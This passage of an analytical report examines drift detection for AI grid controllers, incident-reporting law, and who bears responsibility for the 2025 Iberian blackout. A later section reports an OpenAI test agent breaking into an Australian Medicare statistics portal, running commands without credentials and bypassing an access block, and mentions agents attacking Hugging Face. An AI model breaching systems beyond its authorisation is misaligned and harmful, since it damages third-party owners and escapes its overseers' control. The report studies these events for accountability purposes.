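Suppose a model forecasts the load on a transformer every hour, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 MW. A new data centre then makes the real load 10 MW higher than the forecast on average. Errors of 10 MW were common before, so an alarm set at 30 MW would take about 44 hours on average to go off. A running total, which engineers call a CUSUM, is faster:

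Next total = the larger of 0 and (present total + error − 5 MW)

The error is the actual load minus the forecast. While the forecast is sound, subtracting 5 MW each hour keeps pulling the total back towards zero. After the change, the total grows by about 5 MW an hour, so an alarm at 50 MW goes off after roughly ten hours. False alarms would come about once every five or six weeks, slightly less often than with the simpler alarm. These figures assume that each hour's error is independent of the last. Real forecast errors tend to cluster, for example during a heatwave, so a company should expect more false alarms.

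Drift in a controller is harder to measure, because nobody sees what a different command would have done. The company can run a conventional controller alongside it, disconnected from the equipment, and count how often the two disagree. A rising rate of disagreement is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which controller is wrong.

Besides the takeover triggers described earlier, the controller should lose its authority at once if it is running an unapproved software version or if a log has stopped recording. A drift alarm usually leaves more time, so the company can tighten the limits first, then move to the fallback in a quiet hour while engineers look for the cause.

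A large fleet, such as the vendor's 2,000 MW of batteries, should switch to fallback in stages, because a shared trigger carries the same risk as Germany's 50.2 Hz setting.

Fixed settings need checking too. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that investigators of the Iberian blackout want grid companies to check every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation. Engineers could then correct a wrong setting after a minor event, before it contributes to a large one.

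### Who must report, and how soon

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to DLA Piper (2025), the definition includes an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". It also covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

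The general deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days after the company becomes aware of it, or 10 days if someone may have died, according to Latham & Watkins. For critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*.

The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts. Spain restored power within a day, so a lawyer could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible. An outage that caused deaths or property damage would still meet the definition, but with a later reporting deadline. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition for its vague terms.

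Draft guidance from the European Commission would narrow the duty further. According to Latham & Watkins, sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, would report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. This is faster, but NIS2 mainly binds the organisation running the service. A vendor outside NIS2 would presumably still report under the AI Act, so the authorities might receive two accounts of one failure.

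The term "malfunction" is broader. The draft's examples include significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton. Severe drift could therefore qualify if it led to one of the listed harms. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office, Freshfields notes.

Hunton gives August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty, but after the Digital Omnibus the duty should have no practical effect on infrastructure systems before 2 December 2027.

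In North America, NERC's standards give registered companies one hour to report a cyberattack that has compromised an important control system, and generally 24 hours to report a large loss of load or generation. Both periods start when the company recognises the event, and they apply whether or not AI was involved.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is a good test of how far an investigation can get. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the expert panel that was legally required to investigate it, whose 49 members came from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators. Experts from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian grid companies led the panel. It published its factual findings in October 2025 and its final report, on causes, in March 2026.

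The times and amounts below come from the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from Power Magazine's account of the full report.

| Time | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power swung back and forth across the grid. Control rooms in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raised the voltage | |
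| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduced their output | About 500 MW |
| | Smaller wind and solar units reduced output or disconnected | 208 MW |
| | Net demand on local networks rose, partly because rooftop solar disconnected | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking wind and solar plants with it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
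| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected; the link to Morocco had already gone | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected, and the grid collapsed | |

Spain and Portugal lost their entire load, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to Digital Substation. The three large disconnections totaled 2,010 MW, less than the 3,000 MW that Europe's fastest reserves cover, so the grid could have replaced the lost power, but it could not stop the voltage from rising.

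#### The missing voltage control

Alternating-current equipment exchanges some energy with the grid without consuming it, and engineers call this exchange reactive power. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage.

Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Suppose a plant delivers 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, so the voltage rises. A plant that disconnects absorbs none, which raises the voltage closer to the level at which the next plant disconnects.

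Conventional plants should have compensated, but they only had to match a reactive power target 75% of the time, so a plant could miss its target for an average of six hours a day and still comply. The rule didn't specify how quickly a plant had to respond and set no financial penalty for missing the target. Some plants didn't meet even the 75% requirement.

Spain also had little safety margin for high voltage. Its main lines could occasionally reach 435 kV, whereas Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators were allowed to disconnect above 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

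Official incident thresholds would have given no warning of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. According to a section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this didn't qualify. The earlier swings didn't meet any of the scale's criteria either.

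#### What followed its settings

The emergency plans in both countries cut off customers as designed, and the panel found that the plans met the requirements. The designers had planned for a shortage of power, where cutting off customers helps because frequency is falling. But cutting off customers also takes load off the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The renewable plants with a fixed ratio also followed the rules. At some other plants, the overvoltage protection followed its settings, but the settings were wrong. Owners had set the protection to disconnect at a lower voltage than required, or without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. An investigator who checked only whether each device followed its settings would miss this difference.

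Pv magazine reports that local grid companies had no production data for units below 1 MW. Two inverter manufacturers voluntarily supplied combined figures, which showed rooftop solar systems disconnecting as the voltage rose.

#### What people could still do

The one suitable remedy left to control-room staff was to connect more shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. Reconnecting them took a manual decision and processing time, and the first large disconnection came within a minute, so it would be unfair to blame the people on duty for not acting in time.

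There was more time to act earlier. The voltage had begun to vary noticeably by 10:30. According to Strategic Energy, one of ten conventional plants that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled to control voltage became unavailable the day before, and nobody replaced it. Engineers could also have automated the reactors years earlier, as the panel now recommends.

The panel's simulations show that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The simulations are good evidence about technical causes because they test what would have happened under different conditions. They do not show who was obliged to provide the reserve, and the panel says its report does not allocate liability.

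### Rival accounts and the Spanish regulator

Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre 20 expedients sancionadors a diverses empreses* reports that generating companies say Red Eléctrica knew about the voltage problems from earlier warnings, while Red Eléctrica says power plants failed to absorb enough reactive power. The panel's findings partly support both positions. The missing tenth plant counts against Red Eléctrica, and the plants that missed their targets or disconnected too early count against the generators.

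Spain's government rejects claims that the country's reliance on renewables exposed the grid to a blackout, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout*. The panel's findings mostly fit that view, because the weakness lay in how the rules required renewable plants to operate. In June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, approved a rule letting these plants control voltage.

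After a Senate inquiry, the opposition People's Party held the energy minister and the head of Red Eléctrica's parent company directly responsible for the blackout. It relied partly on recordings of operators discussing problems in the months and hours beforehand, according to Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026). The governing Socialists called the blackout "multifactorial" and systemic. The recordings could help show that someone foresaw the danger, but that would not rule out a systemic cause.

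The CNMC opened 20 cases in April 2026. Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026) reports that one alleges a very serious breach by Red Eléctrica of its duties in scheduling generation for the day of the blackout. The other 19 concern power plants. The CNMC said that the conduct under investigation did not in itself mean the companies had caused the blackout. A plant may have broken a rule for months without contributing to the blackout, or contributed to it without breaking any rule.

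The cases are slow, and none appears to have ended in a fine so far:

- In October 2026 the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).
- Later that month it issued a warning to Red Eléctrica over coordination failures, Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026) reports.
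- By 3 December it had calculated its first proposed fines, for minor breaches with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).
- El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts three very serious cases, against Red Eléctrica's parent, Iberdrola and apparently the operator of the Ascó and Vandellós nuclear plants.

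The CNMC is also judging events that its own decisions helped shape. It had confirmed that voltages up to 435 kV were acceptable on occasion, and three of its staff sat on the expert panel, where Red Eléctrica also had a seat. These members brought data and knowledge the panel needed, but someone independent of both organisations should assess whether the rules ought to have changed sooner.

### An AI agent in somebody else's system

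The companies under investigation in Spain ran parts of the grid that failed. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, by contrast, had no connection with the portal.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it got the portal's server to carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government rated the impact as low.

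| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 5 |

(Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference.)

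The weakness stayed open for 88 days. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 of those days without the portal's owner knowing. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach only on 19 September.

OpenAI said it had spent the interval "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Australia's investigation is also examining why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian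 government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI had the records that Spain's plant owners lacked, but took almost two months to find the breach in them. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. An alert when the agent bypassed an access block would have been far more useful than a search months later.

OpenAI could stop its agent but had to rely on Services Australia to repair the portal. Services Australia had no control over the agent, so each needed the other to report quickly. A government taskforce is considering whether the breach was a crime, and mandatory reporting of such incidents was still only a proposal in October.

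### Four questions for the investigator

It is safer for an investigator to start with the rule the machine followed and work forward, asking in this order who set it, who could foresee its effect, who could change it and who had a duty to act. An investigator who starts with the person nearest the failure will often stop there. Each answer needs a date, because what everyone knows after a blackout may have been unclear the day before.

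| Rule or decision | Who set it | Who could foresee its effect | Who could change it | Who had a duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio for renewables | Authors of the Spanish rules | Probably the CNMC and Red Eléctrica | CNMC | Disputed; plants that complied had done their part |
| Protection that disconnected too early | Plant owner | Plant owner, by checking the requirement | Plant owner | Plant owner |
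| Nine voltage-control plants instead of ten | Red Eléctrica | Red Eléctrica | Red Eléctrica, the day before | Red Eléctrica, if the CNMC proves its case |
| Rooftop inverters disconnecting together | Authors of connection rules and manufacturers | Manufacturers, from their own data | Manufacturers, where they have remote access | Apparently nobody |
| The OpenAI agent's access to the internet | OpenAI | OpenAI, more clearly after July than in June | OpenAI | OpenAI for its agent, Services Australia for its portal; a duty to report is unsettled |

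The second row is the easiest to judge, because one owner could foresee the problem, could correct it and was obliged to do so. Charging that owner with any of the blackout's costs would still require showing that the early disconnection made a difference.

The entry in the last row changes with time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three weeks after the Medicare breach, so in June the company had less reason to expect such behaviour. By 12 August it knew about both incidents, so the case against its delay in reporting is stronger than the case against its original test.

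Blaming someone who had the duty but no means of changing anything repeats the injustice of the moral crumple zone. The rooftop inverters present the opposite problem, since their manufacturers had data and sometimes access, but apparently no duty to use either. Punishing the manufacturers for breaking a rule that didn't exist would be hard to justify, but the investigator should still name them and recommend who ought to have the duty before the next failure.
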